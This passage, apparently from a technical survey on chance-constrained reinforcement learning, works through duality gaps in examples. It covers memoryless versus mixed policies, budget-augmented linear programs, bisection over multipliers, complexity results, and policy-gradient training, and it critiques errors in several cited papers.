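For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is convex in p, so its maximum lies at an endpoint. It equals 0.1λ at p = 0 and 10 − 0.9λ at p = 1. D(λ) is the larger of these two values, and it is lowest where they are equal, at λ = 10. The dual value is 1.0 and the duality gap is about 0.895, even though Slater's condition holds.

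The dual value is also the highest expected reward any policy can earn here, with or without memory. An episode earns at most 10 if it contains a risky step and nothing otherwise, so E[R] ≤ 10 · P(C ≥ 1), which is at most 1 for a feasible policy. The mixed policy earns exactly 1. Restricting the choice to memoryless policies therefore loses nearly nine-tenths of the available reward.

The loss grows with episode length. With N steps and the same limit, the dual value is 0.1N, while the best memoryless reward is N(1 − 0.9^(1/N)), which never exceeds −ln 0.9, or about 0.1054. At 100 steps, the dual value is 10 and the best memoryless reward is about 0.105. A memoryless agent can take more risky steps only by spreading them over more episodes, and each additional episode counts as a violation.

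Maximizing the Lagrangian over memoryless policies does not yield the best memoryless policy for any fixed penalty λ. When λ is below 10, the Lagrangian is largest if the agent always takes the risky action, and when λ is above 10, it is largest if the agent always takes the safe one. At λ = 10 these two policies give the same value, and every value of p between them gives a lower one.

At the constrained optimum, p ≈ 0.0105, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to p is zero when λ ≈ 1.10, but the point is a minimum of the Lagrangian over p. With λ held at 1.10, gradient ascent moves to p = 1 if it starts slightly above this point and to p = 0 if it starts slightly below. A solver that tests only for zero derivatives would wrongly accept this pair of p and λ.

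The dual multiplier also overstates how much loosening the limit would increase the best memoryless reward. Raising δ from 0.10 to 0.11 increases that reward by about 0.011, close to what the local multiplier of 1.10 predicts. The dual multiplier of 10 predicts an increase of 0.1. An engineer who used it to decide whether to loosen a safety limit would overestimate the benefit by a factor of about nine, unless the deployed system could mix policies.

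### Reading the gap from the convex hull

In the earlier picture of policies as points, with violation probability on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical, memoryless policies with a constant p trace a curve from (0, 0), where the policy is always safe, to (1, 10), where it is always risky. The curve lies well below the straight line between its ends. At a violation probability of 0.5, the expected reward is 0.67 on the curve and 5 on the line. At 0.9, it is 2.06 on the curve and 9 on the line.

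The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. The upper edge of this curve's hull is the straight line. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is a linear function of a policy's two coordinates. Its value at a weighted average of points never exceeds its highest value at those points, so its maximum over the hull equals its maximum over the curve. Replacing the curve with its hull therefore leaves D(λ) unchanged for every λ, so the dual value is also unchanged.

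When Slater's condition holds, the dual value is the highest reward in the hull among points whose violation probability is at most δ. The duality gap is the dual value minus the reward of the best feasible policy in the class. In the ten-step example, the hull reaches a reward of 1.0 at δ = 0.1, while the curve reaches only 0.105.

Schmid and colleagues use the same picture for joint chance constraints and prove that mixed policies attain exactly the convex hull of what deterministic policies attain, which is why mixing can close a duality gap. They also apply it to model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans its inputs for the next several steps. Some of these controllers choose inputs that do not depend on the states the system will reach. This class of policies is very restricted, and its attainable set may be nonconvex, which can open a duality gap. Schmid and colleagues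 suggest that optimizing over mixtures of input sequences could restore strong duality.

A non-convex problem has a duality gap only if its optimal cost, as a function of the constraint limit, lies above its convex envelope at the chosen limit. In *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025) study a noisy system, such as a mobile robot among obstacles, that must stay in a safe region until a fixed time with at least a given probability. They prove that the gap is zero under an assumption on the dynamics and the cost function, without approximating the probability.

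Their formulation ends the run when the system leaves the safe region. The failure probability is then the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 if the system stops on the boundary of the region and 0 if it is still inside at the end. In the Lagrangian, this indicator becomes a penalty at the end of the run, so dynamic programming can maximize the Lagrangian exactly. The policies are ordinary feedback rules and are not chosen at random before the run.

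A planner can certify a zero gap without knowing the shape of the whole set. Suppose that for some λ, a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian has a violation probability of exactly δ. Its penalty term is zero, so its reward equals D(λ). No feasible policy can earn more than D(λ), so this policy is optimal and the gap is zero. To use this test, the planner solves the penalized problem for a range of multipliers and records the violation probability each time. If the probability equals δ at any of them, there is no gap. If it jumps across δ, as it does from 1 to 0 at λ = 10 in the ten-step example, a gap is possible, and the planner should look for other maximizers at that multiplier. The test requires exact maximization, because a jump during training may only mean that the learner has reached a poor local optimum.

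### A published counterexample with two states

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a duality gap can appear in a problem with only two states. They limit the peak cost, the largest cost of any single step in an episode, because one severe failure can be catastrophic even if the total cost is small. Earlier work had used Lagrangian methods to train agents under such limits but had not established strong duality.

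In their example, the agent starts in a state with two actions. Action a0 gives a reward of 4, has no cost and ends the episode. Action a1 gives a reward of 8, has a cost of 1/2 and leaves the agent in the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may not exceed 0.4.

The peak cost of an episode is 1/2 if the agent ever plays a1, and zero otherwise. The limit of 0.4 is therefore equivalent to

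P(the agent ever plays a1) ≤ 0.8,

which is a chance constraint. Since a0 ends the episode, the agent plays a1 at some point only if it does so at the first step.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider stationary policies, which choose a0 with the same probability p whenever the agent is in the starting state. Such a policy earns (8 − 4p)/(0.1 + 0.9p), which falls as p rises. Its probability of ever playing a1 is 1 − p, so the constraint requires p ≥ 0.2. The best feasible policy has p = 0.2 and earns 7.2/0.28, or about 25.7.

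The Lagrangian is again convex in p, so its maximum over p is at an endpoint. Always playing a1 earns 80 and exceeds the limit on expected peak cost by 0.1, so the Lagrangian there is 80 − 0.1λ. Playing a0 immediately earns 4 and is below the limit by 0.4, so the Lagrangian there is 4 + 0.4λ. The two are equal at λ = 152, which gives the dual minimum of 64.8. The duality gap is therefore about 39.1, which is larger than the best stationary reward.

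The printed proof reaches the same dual value with a multiplier of −152, although the paper requires nonnegative multipliers. The multiplier is negative because the proof subtracts the penalty in the Lagrangian, when it should add it since the paper minimizes negative reward. Correcting the sign changes the multiplier to 152, and the counterexample still holds.

A mixed policy removes the gap. Before the episode, let the agent choose "always a1" with probability 0.8 and "a0" with probability 0.2. It ever plays a1 with probability 0.8, exactly the limit, and earns

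0.8 · 80 + 0.2 · 4 = 64.8.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to a loss of convexity in the occupancy measure. The example supports this, but only for the stationary policies they consider. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure as the mixture plays a0 with probability 0.2/8.2 (about 0.024). It earns the same 64.8 as the mixture but plays a1 in 97.6% of episodes. As in the ten-step example, deriving a memoryless policy from the averaged measure preserves the reward but violates the limit.

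The agent doesn't need to remember its past actions here. It can reproduce the mixture by choosing a1 with probability 0.8 at the first step and always choosing it afterwards, because only an agent that began with a1 is still playing after the first step. Letting the action probabilities depend on time is enough to close this gap, although it made no difference in the ten-step example. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) gives a general reason to allow this dependence on time. When the objective is discounted but the violation probability is not, the best policy may have to change over time.

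Mixing policies works here because the constraint is an expectation, and a mixture averages its policies' violation probabilities. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues start from a stricter requirement, that no state the agent can reach exceeds the cost limit, and then replace it with a constraint on the expected peak cost. Under the strict requirement, with a limit of 0.4, the agent may never play a1, so the best reward is 4. Mixing cannot raise this reward because it does not average worst cases. A policy that plays a1 in even one episode in a million is still infeasible.

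The paper's experiments do not show how much the duality gap matters in practice, and nobody computed the gap for either task. On CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a primal-dual method got less reward than the paper's alternative and exceeded the cost limit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an earlier Lagrangian method for peak costs met the limit in training and got more reward than the paper's main method. The HalfCheetah comparison is uneven because only the main method was training under random changes in gravity.

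### Gaps caused by worst-case transitions

A constrained problem can also have a duality gap when every cost is an ordinary average. In a robust constrained MDP, the designer knows only a range of possible transition probabilities. The policy must meet the expected-cost limit under the model in that range that is worst for cost, and it is scored by its expected reward under the model that is worst for reward. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a problem can have a duality gap.

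The example has two states, home and away. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in the home state, where it can either stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent always returns home from the away state. The discount factor is 0.5, and the expected discounted number of visits to the away state must be at least some threshold.

Reward is lowest in the model where leaving home fails least often, because the agent then spends less time at home, while the constraint is worst in the model where leaving fails most often. The same policy has a different occupancy measure in each model, so the worst-case reward and the worst-case constraint value depend on different measures.

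The gap of 21/22 printed in the paper is wrong because it uses a threshold of 1, which no policy can meet. Even an agent that tries to leave at every opportunity makes only 2/9 of a discounted visit in the worst case. The printed values also violate weak duality, since the supposed constrained optimum of 0.5 is above the dual value of about −0.45. Reviewers can quickly check any claimed counterexample for this violation.

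With a threshold of 0.1, the paper's formulas do give a valid gap. The best memoryless policy tries to leave with probability 0.421 and earns 1.727, while the dual value is 1.755. The gap of 0.027 is less than 2% of the optimum, and no feasible threshold makes it noticeably larger with these transition probabilities. The theorem is correct, but the example is not evidence that such gaps are usually large.

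A mixture of policies again attains the dual value. The agent tries to leave at every opportunity in 45% of episodes and stays home in the others. A memoryless policy would have to try to leave with probability 0.373 to match the mixture's reward under the worst model for reward, but with probability 0.421 to match its number of away visits under the worst model for the constraint, so no single memoryless policy can do both. If the transition probabilities are known, the two probabilities are equal and the gap disappears.

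Ma and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that proves strong duality for robust problems by drawing a deterministic policy at the start of each episode. They consider this a change to the problem, because the classical definition uses memoryless randomized policies. The choice of definition doesn't affect the optimal reward for known transitions and expected costs, but it does in the robust problem. Any claim about strong duality there therefore needs to specify the policy class.

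They also note that a gap does not rule out a primal-dual algorithm converging to the constrained optimum. If there is a gap and the optimal policy exactly meets the limit, as in this example, that policy does not maximize the Lagrangian at any fixed multiplier. An algorithm that keeps changing the multiplier, or takes only small policy steps, may still reach that policy, but a proof that it will cannot rely on strong duality.

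### Applying the test

Whether a chance constraint can open a duality gap depends on the policy class. The test is whether, for any two policies in the class and any weight, the class also contains a policy that earns at least the weighted average of their rewards and violates the limit with at most the weighted average of their probabilities. If it always does, the perturbation function is concave, and the rest of the zero-gap proof applies under Slater's condition. If for some pair and weight it does not, a gap is possible, and its size depends on how far the class's best reward at δ lies below that of its convex hull.

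The answer for the ten-step example changes with the class, although the dual value is 1.0 in every row:

| Policy class | Contains its mixtures? | Best feasible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with any memory | No | 0 |
| Random, same probability at every step | No | 0.105 |
| Random, probability depends on time | No | 0.105 |
| Random, remembers past states only | No | 0.105 |
| Random, remembers past states and actions | Yes | 1.0 |
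| One deterministic policy drawn before the episode | Yes | 1.0 |

A deterministic policy earns nothing because the environment is also deterministic, so the policy's violation probability is either 0 or 1. In a stochastic environment, deterministic policies could have many different violation probabilities, and the gap might be small or absent.

Remembering past states does not help in this example because the state never changes. The agent needs to know whether it has already played risky. This matters for policies built from recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. If such a network receives only the states, and a separate routine samples each action from the network's output probabilities, the network has no record of which actions the agent took. In the ten-step example, it can therefore do no better than a memoryless policy. Adding the previous action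 or the cost so far to the network's input would remove the problem.

*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026), a paper on sequential experiments, avoids this difficulty by stating the mixing assumption. The learner randomly picks one of two complete policies before the episode and follows it to the end. The paper warns that randomizing individual actions does not automatically make the attainable set convex. This warning is consistent with the equivalence between mixed and history-dependent policies, provided that the history includes the agent's own actions.

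The test also applies to methods that never use a multiplier. Lu and Yi define policies that depend on the current state and a summary of the trajectory; memoryless policies are the special case where the summary never changes. Their model-based method searches a finite set of deterministic policies of this kind. Such a set generally does not contain mixtures of its policies, so replacing the search with a penalty could introduce a duality gap. Lu and Yi avoid the question by assuming access to a planner that solves the constrained problem directly.

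## Recovering strong duality by tracking the budget and mixing policies

A violation probability is itself an expected value. Let the indicator 1{C ≥ b} equal 1 in an episode whose cost reaches the budget and 0 in any other episode. Then

P(C ≥ b) = E[1{C ≥ b}] = Σ_τ P(τ) · 1{C(τ) ≥ b},

where P(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ under the policy. The right side is linear in these probabilities, and a mixed policy simply averages them. So a chance constraint is linear after all, but not in variables that a planner can easily use. The occupancy measure is not detailed enough, as the previous section showed, and the full list of trajectories is too long. The ten-step example already has 1,024 of them, and with 100 steps there would be more than 10^30.

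The planner can use the budget-augmented state, which includes the cost accumulated so far, instead of the full history, because the indicator depends on the trajectory only through its total cost.

### A linear program over states and spending

Suppose an episode has N steps and every cost is a nonnegative whole number. Let k be the cost spent so far, capped at b. An episode starts with k = 0, and a step of cost c changes k to min(k + c, b). The cap is harmless because the constraint depends only on whether the total cost reaches b. We then define a terminal cost that is 1 if the episode ends with k = b and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is P(C ≥ b), so the chance constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint with limit δ on an MDP whose states are the pairs (s, k).

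Let ρ_t(s, k, a) be the probability that at step t the agent is in state s, has spent k and takes action a. Let q(s, k) be the probability that the episode ends in s with k spent. The linear program is

maximize Σ_t Σ_{s, k, a} r(s, a) · ρ_t(s, k, a)

subject to the flow equations on the augmented states,

Σ_s q(s, b) ≤ δ,

and nonnegative variables. The results for expected-cost constraints now apply. There is no duality gap, and some optimal policy randomizes in at most one augmented state, at one time step.

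*Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) uses this construction for a constraint that the total reward reach a target with at least a given probability. In the paper's example of why the running total matters, a first step adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +1 or −2 with equal probability, and the goal is to finish at 0 or above. Always taking the sure 0 and always gambling each succeed half the time. Gambling only after a loss succeeds three-quarters of the time, but the agent can follow this policy only if it can see its running total.

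In the ten-step example, b = 1, so k is either 0 or 1. Let y_t be the probability that the agent takes its first risky action at step t. Once k = 1, further risky actions no longer affect the terminal cost, so the agent should play risky until the end, which earns 11 − t in total. The linear program reduces to

maximize Σ_t (11 − t) · y_t subject to Σ_t y_t ≤ 0.1.

The solution is y_1 = 0.1, which gives the mixed policy found earlier. Its reward of 1.0 equals the dual value, so the duality gap is zero. Raising δ from 0.10 to 0.11 now raises the best reward by 0.1, which matches the optimal multiplier of 10. For memoryless policies, that multiplier overstated the value of a looser limit.

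With a larger budget, the best policy makes more use of the counter. If b = 3, every episode can include two risky steps without violating the limit. The best policy plays risky twice, then randomizes only once, at k = 2, continuing with probability 0.1 and stopping otherwise. It earns 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 10 = 2.8.

### Strong duality with continuous states and actions

Strong duality follows from linear-programming duality when the states and actions are finite. Schmid and colleagues (2023) also prove it for continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps, and their argument leads to an algorithm. Their constraint limits the probability of ever leaving a safe set. They add to the state a binary variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the system leaves the set.

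For a cumulative cost, the capped counter k of spent cost already records whether a violation has happened, so a separate binary variable is unnecessary. Call an augmented state (s, k) safe if k < b. With nonnegative costs, k never falls, so an episode that leaves the safe set cannot return. An episode leaves the safe set if and only if C ≥ b, so the theorem applies to P(C ≥ b) once the state includes k.

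When costs can be negative, the agent can exceed its budget and later return below it, as a drone might by recharging in flight. If running out of charge at any moment is a failure, the model needs both the current charge and a flag that stays set once the charge has run out. If only the final total matters, the planner must not cap k at b, because the agent may still recover.

The proof starts by fixing a multiplier λ. The Lagrangian on the augmented state then describes an ordinary MDP in which the agent collects its rewards and incurs a single penalty of λ if it violates the limit. Dynamic programming solves this MDP backwards from the last step and returns a deterministic policy that depends only on the augmented state and the time. Schmid and colleagues assume that the action set is compact and that transition probabilities and step costs vary continuously with the action, which ensures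 that a best action exists.

Next they consider mixtures. As noted earlier, mixed policies attain exactly the convex hull of the points that deterministic policies attain, so for some λ a line touches the hull's upper edge at the constrained optimum. With only two coordinates, reward and violation probability, each point on this edge is either a single deterministic policy or a mixture of two. The paper states the two-policy result for every point of the hull, which is too strong because three points can form a triangle, and no mixture of just two of them reaches its interior. Optimal policies lie on the edge, so the error does not affect the theorem.

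If the edge curves strictly at the optimum, one deterministic policy is enough. Mixing matters when the edge is straight there, as in the ten-step example.

### Finding the two policies by bisection

A larger fine never increases the violation probability of the best policy. To see this, let π maximize the Lagrangian at λ and π′ maximize it at a larger λ′, and write p and p′ for their violation probabilities. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own multiplier:

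V(π) − λp ≥ V(π′) − λp′ and V(π′) − λ′p′ ≥ V(π) − λ′p.

Adding the inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(p − p′) ≥ 0, so p′ ≤ p. The planner can therefore search for the right multiplier by bisection.

Two preliminary calculations rule out the easy cases. If the policy with the lowest possible violation probability still exceeds δ, the problem is infeasible. If the policy with the highest reward already meets the limit, it is the solution. Otherwise, let V_max be the reward of the unconstrained policy, and let V_safe and p_safe be the reward and violation probability of the safest one. The search starts with the interval from 0 to

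(V_max − V_safe)/(δ − p_safe).

At each round, the planner solves the MDP at the midpoint. If the resulting policy violates the limit too often, the midpoint becomes the new lower end, and otherwise it becomes the new upper end. When the search stops, the planner has a policy from the lower end with violation probability p_low > δ and one from the upper end with p_high ≤ δ. It uses the riskier policy with probability

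w = (δ − p_high)/(p_low − p_high),

which makes the overall violation probability exactly δ. The reward lost by stopping early is at most w(1 − w) times the width of the interval times p_low − p_high, so the bound at least halves on average with each round.

In the ten-step example, the starting interval runs from 0 to 10/0.1 = 100. The best policy always plays safe at λ = 50, 25 and 12.5, and always plays risky at 6.25. After these four rounds, p_low = 1 and p_high = 0, so w = 0.1 and the mixture earns 1.0, which is optimal. The error bound is still 0.09 · 6.25, or about 0.56, so a planner that relied on it would continue for several more rounds. Schmid and colleagues needed 20 rounds to bring the bound below one millionth in one test, where a vehicle steers around an unsafe area.

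After a violation, the penalty applies whatever the agent does next, so its best continuation does not depend on λ. The planner can therefore solve that part once and repeat the dynamic programming for each new λ only over states where the limit has not been exceeded. The same property makes the resulting policies behave badly after a violation.

### Infinite horizons

An infinite horizon has no last step at which to apply the penalty, so Cordiano and colleagues add a second binary variable that equals 1 only at the step of the first violation. Its expected sum over all time is the probability of ever violating the limit, which gives the constraint the additive form that a constrained MDP needs. They also store the current discount factor γ^t, which lets the policy depend on time. With these three extra variables, they prove strong duality under Slater's condition by mixing policies, much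 as in the finite-horizon case.

Requiring feasibility is more restrictive over an infinite horizon. If random disturbances never fade and can be arbitrarily large, a system will typically leave any bounded safe set eventually, whatever the policy. Cordiano and colleagues show that a problem can still be feasible with unbounded disturbances if the risk at each step falls quickly enough. Suppose a robot starts at distance 1 from its target, its expected squared distance halves at every step, and every unsafe point is at a squared distance of at least 40. By Markov's inequality, the violation probability at step t is at most 0.5^t/40. These bounds sum to 0.05, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe point is at most 0.05.

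The paper makes further assumptions so that the dynamic programming converges to a deterministic policy at each multiplier. The dynamics and step costs must be continuous, the costs bounded, and the safe set and action set compact. In the region where the method operates, the next state must also have zero probability of landing on the boundary of the safe set.

Cordiano and colleagues also claim that adjusting the multiplier leads to a single deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible, so no mixing is needed. Their proof uses a limit theorem that applies only if the violation probabilities of successive policies converge. They do not converge in the ten-step example, because the best policy's violation probability switches between 1 and 0 whenever the multiplier crosses 10. No deterministic policy in that example can earn the optimal reward while keeping the violation probability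 within the allowed limit. Anyone using the method should therefore check whether the probabilities converge, and mix two policies if they do not.

### When randomness in the environment replaces the coin toss

Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, gives a condition under which ordinary deterministic feedback closes the duality gap. The result applies to the continuous-time setting described earlier, where noise constantly disturbs the system and the run ends at the first failure. Patil assumes that the failure probability of the best policy changes continuously with the multiplier. If this probability starts above δ and falls below it as the multiplier grows, it must equal δ at some multiplier, and the earlier test for a zero gap then applies. Patil conjectures that continuity holds under mild conditions but leaves the proof to future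 work. The theorem also requires noise to enter the system in the same directions as the control, and the penalty on control to be smaller where the noise is stronger.

A related result covers decisions made once, after observing a random condition, such as how much power to give each user of a wireless network. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), in *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*, prove strong duality for many such problems even when the performance function is not convex. The main condition is that the randomness is nonatomic, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A decision rule can then use the environment's randomness in place of a coin toss, by splitting the outcomes into sets of any desired probability and acting differently on each.

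Their theorem allows constraints on any convex risk measure, such as conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst fraction δ of cases. It excludes value-at-risk, the cost threshold that only a fraction δ of cases exceed, because value-at-risk is not convex. Some chance constraints are still allowed. If the budget b is fixed, the indicator of a violation can serve as the performance function, and its expectation is the violation probability. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis cite earlier work that proves strong duality under similar conditions for expectations of functions, even discontinuous ones. But neither result covers an MDP, where an action changes which states the agent faces later.

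### The size of the augmented problem

Eliminating the duality gap requires a larger model. The linear program described earlier, with 1,000 states and 10 actions, had 10,000 variables. Tracking a budget of 100 units adds 101 spending levels, which raises the total to about a million variables, not counting a separate copy for each time step. If the drone also had a 60-minute limit on flying time, the planner would need a second counter with 61 levels, raising the total to about 62 million.

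Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems mathematically, call problems with several such limits percentile queries. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether one policy can satisfy several probability requirements at once. For example, a journey might have to finish within one time limit in at least 50% of cases and within a longer limit in at least 95%. Both requirements concern time, so they can share a counter, but a requirement on fuel would need its own. For nonnegative costs that accumulate until the system reaches a target, the augmented model has at most about |S| · (v + 2)^m states, where v is the largest threshold and m is the number of different costs.

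Randour and colleagues prove that if costs can be positive or negative, no algorithm can answer every query with four or more cost dimensions. Discounting also causes difficulties, because discounted totals are generally not whole numbers and can differ on almost every trajectory. With discounting, even a model with one state and two actions can encode the question of whether some infinite sequence of zeros and ones has a discounted sum of exactly t. Nobody has found an algorithm that always answers this question, or shown that none exists. The paper therefore allows answers to be wrong within a small margin around the thresholds.

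### Why strong duality does not make the problem easy

Xu and Mannor prove that the chance-constrained problem is NP-hard by encoding the knapsack problem in it. In the knapsack problem, each item i has a value v_i and a weight w_i, and the question is whether some selection is worth at least V and weighs at most W. In their MDP, the agent takes or skips the items one at a time. Skipping an item earns nothing. Taking item i earns v_i, but with probability 1 − 2^(−w_i) the agent receives a penalty so large that it can no longer reach V. If the items it takes have total weight w, it avoids every penalty with probability 2^(−w). It can therefore reach V with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

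The printed proof has a gap, because writing the probability 2^(−w) takes about w binary digits, whereas writing w takes only about log w. The MDP can therefore be exponentially larger than the knapsack problem it encodes. Dividing each exponent by W repairs the argument, making the survival probabilities 2^(−w_i/W) and the threshold about 1/2. A total weight of W is then still distinguishable from W + 1 after the probabilities are rounded to a modest number of digits.

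A zero duality gap does not reduce this difficulty. Calculating D(λ) at even a single multiplier requires solving the augmented MDP. If all rewards are zero, this means finding the policy with the lowest violation probability, which is already NP-hard.

Xu and Mannor's linear program runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows with the size of the costs rather than their number of digits. The running time therefore depends heavily on the choice of units. A battery measured in whole percentages has 101 levels, but the same battery measured in joules could have hundreds of thousands.

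Rounding the costs reduces the number of levels and introduces a bounded error. Suppose the planner rounds each step's cost down to a multiple of ε/N, solves the augmented linear program and uses the resulting policy. Rounding down can only loosen the constraint, so the policy earns at least the true optimum. Over N steps, the rounded total is less than ε below the real one, so the real cost reaches b + ε with probability at most δ. Xu and Mannor use such a grid for costs that are not whole numbers. With N = 100, b = 100 and ε = 1, the counter has about 10,000 levels. To keep the original budget, the planner can solve the problem for b − ε instead, but the policy may then earn less than the optimum.

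Without randomization, the linear program no longer applies. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an approximation method that covers deterministic policies and a fixed number of constraints of different types. The agent carries an allowance of violation probability. At each step, it chooses an action and divides the allowance among the possible next states, so that the average allowance, weighted by the transition probabilities, does not exceed the current one. A state can receive a larger share if taking risks there earns a lot of reward. Choosing the best division is a knapsack problem, which McMahan solves approximately by rounding.

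The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward, and its cost exceeds b + ε with probability at most δ + ε. The running time is polynomial if the costs are not too large, but the bound grows quickly as ε shrinks. With one chance constraint and the extra states that track the spent cost, it grows as 1/ε^9, so halving ε multiplies it by 512. McMahan also proves that if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly satisfies them is NP-hard. The method is therefore more useful for showing which problems are tractable in principle than for solving large ones.

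### What the optimal policy does with its violations

In the ten-step example, the first risky step of an episode uses some of the allowed violation probability and the next nine use none. An optimal policy therefore takes as many of its risky steps as it can in episodes where it has already taken one.

Schmid and colleagues (2023) observed the same behaviour in simulation. A vehicle that had entered a restricted area continued through it if that route had a lower cost, because leaving early no longer had any benefit. In a fishery model, the objective was to maximize the catch over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above a critical level with probability 0.75. Below that level, the stock almost never recovered. When a collapse became likely, the policy was to catch whatever fish remained.

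Schmid and colleagues call such policies controversial for many applications because the controller fails deliberately. They consider the formulation suitable when the system resets after each run, the operator repeats the run many times, and the constraint no longer matters after a violation, none of which is true of a fishery.

A further objection to mixing is that its guarantee holds only before the policy is drawn. In the ten-step example, the mixed policy has a violation probability of 0.1 before the draw, but afterwards the operator knows whether this episode will have a violation. Someone exposed to the risk might reasonably ask for a guarantee that still holds then. Requiring each policy in the mixture to meet the limit would rule out the risky one and reduce the best reward from 1.0 to 0. A regulator who accepts a limit of 10% should therefore specify whether the designer may meet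 it by choosing between policies at random.

One simple remedy is to limit how bad a violation can be. In the ten-step example, a designer could forbid the risky action after three uses. The counter would then stop at 3, and the best reward would fall from 1.0 to 0.3, since a tenth of episodes would have three risky steps. The agent would still violate the limit deliberately, but each violation would do less damage.

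Patil's formulation stops counting costs when the system fails, so it doesn't need to specify what the controller does afterwards. But a failed run then avoids the running costs that a successful one would still incur, so failing early can be attractive, and only the multiplier discourages it.

### Counting only the cost of successful runs

The 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues, which introduced the delivery robot described earlier, changes the objective so that failing no longer lowers the cost. It gives each run a weight between 0 and 1. The planner minimizes the weighted cost while keeping the total weighted probability of safe runs at or above 1 − δ. Unsafe runs get a weight of zero because costs are nonnegative and unsafe runs do not count toward this total.

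If every safe run had a weight of 1, the controller could lower its score by crashing a run whose cost had grown too high. The planner therefore chooses the weights too. At multiplier λ, a run should count only if it is safe and its cost is less than λ. A run with a cost of λ or more gets a weight of zero whether or not it ends safely, so the controller gains nothing by crashing it.

The paper illustrates the change with a single choice between two actions. The first costs nothing and always fails, while the second costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success probability is 0.25. Under the usual objective, the best policy takes the second action half the time, which gives 25% success at an average cost of 0.5. Under the new objective, always taking the second action is also optimal, with half the weight on each successful run, and it succeeds 50% of the time.

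However, the new objective does not favor the policy that always tries, because both policies have a weighted cost of 0.25. The proposed second optimization is meant to pick the safest of the tied policies, but it counts safe runs with their weights. Both policies have a weighted success probability of 0.25, so the tie remains. Maximizing the unweighted probability of success, while keeping the weighted cost at its minimum, would select the policy that always tries. The paper's larger simulations showed no measurable ambiguity of this kind.

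They compared the two objectives on four maps, each with a required success probability of 0.6. The new objective lowered the average energy use of successful runs on all four, from 9.21 to 7.04 on a map with scattered obstacles but only from 16.38 to 16.23 on the simplest one. Failed runs used less than 1 on average under the usual objective, mostly because the robot stayed near its starting point, and between 4.10 and 6.85 under the new one, because the robot was attempting the delivery. As a result, the average over all runs rose on every map, from 9.84 to 12.53 on the simplest. The usual policy is still better for an operator who pays for the energy of every run and does not mind which deliveries fail.

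The new problem also has strong duality, and the planner can solve it with the same bisection. But the planner has to track the energy spent, even though the constraint concerns only safety, because the final weight depends on the total cost. In the experiments, this turned a grid of 50 × 50 positions into 562,500 augmented states, and solving the problem for one multiplier took 80 to 110 seconds.

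## Training directly on the violation probability

The linear program and the bisection method require known transition probabilities and a budget-augmented model small enough to solve. A designer who has only a simulator, or a model too large to enumerate, can instead train a policy by trial and error, with a penalty of λ for every episode whose cost reaches the budget.

### Estimating the gradient from episodes

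Let the action probabilities π(a | s) depend on a vector of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The violation indicator 1{C ≥ b} jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful derivative, but training does not have to differentiate it. Changing θ changes how likely each trajectory is, not what the trajectory costs. A trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of P(τ) is P(τ) times the derivative of log P(τ), so the transition probabilities drop out:

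∇L = E[(R − λ · 1{C ≥ b}) · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)].

In each round, the learner runs a batch of episodes, averages the expression in brackets over the batch, and moves θ a small step in the direction of that average. It then updates λ by the usual rule, estimating the excess violation as v̂ − δ, where v̂ is the fraction of episodes in the batch that reached the budget.

Chow and colleagues gave an early analysis of this procedure. In their version, the policy's step sizes shrink more slowly than the multiplier's, so the policy has time to adjust to each value of λ. They also cap λ, and double the cap if λ settles there. They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum of the chance-constrained problem, assuming among other things that episodes have bounded length and that some policy's violation probability is strictly below the limit. They do this by showing that training ends at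 a local saddle point, where the policy is locally best for the multiplier and the update rule leaves the multiplier unchanged.

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a buyer who has 20 steps to purchase a good. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves, and waiting has a small cost. The discounted total cost may reach 3 in at most 5% of runs. Without the constraint, policy-gradient training gave an average cost of 1.177 and a 95th percentile of 4.005. With the constraint, the average rose to 1.994 and the 95th percentile fell to 2.000, well inside the limit. They attribute slack of this kind to local optima. Running the unconstrained policy in a small share of episodes would have used up some of the slack and lowered the average cost.

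A second version of the algorithm gives the policy a budget-augmented state and learns a value function alongside it. The constraint lowered the 95th percentile of cost from 3.220 to 2.300, but the average cost of the worst 5% of runs rose from 3.331 to 4.006. The policy still met its limit, because a chance constraint restricts only how often the cost exceeds a threshold, not by how much.

### Why training fails in the ten-step example

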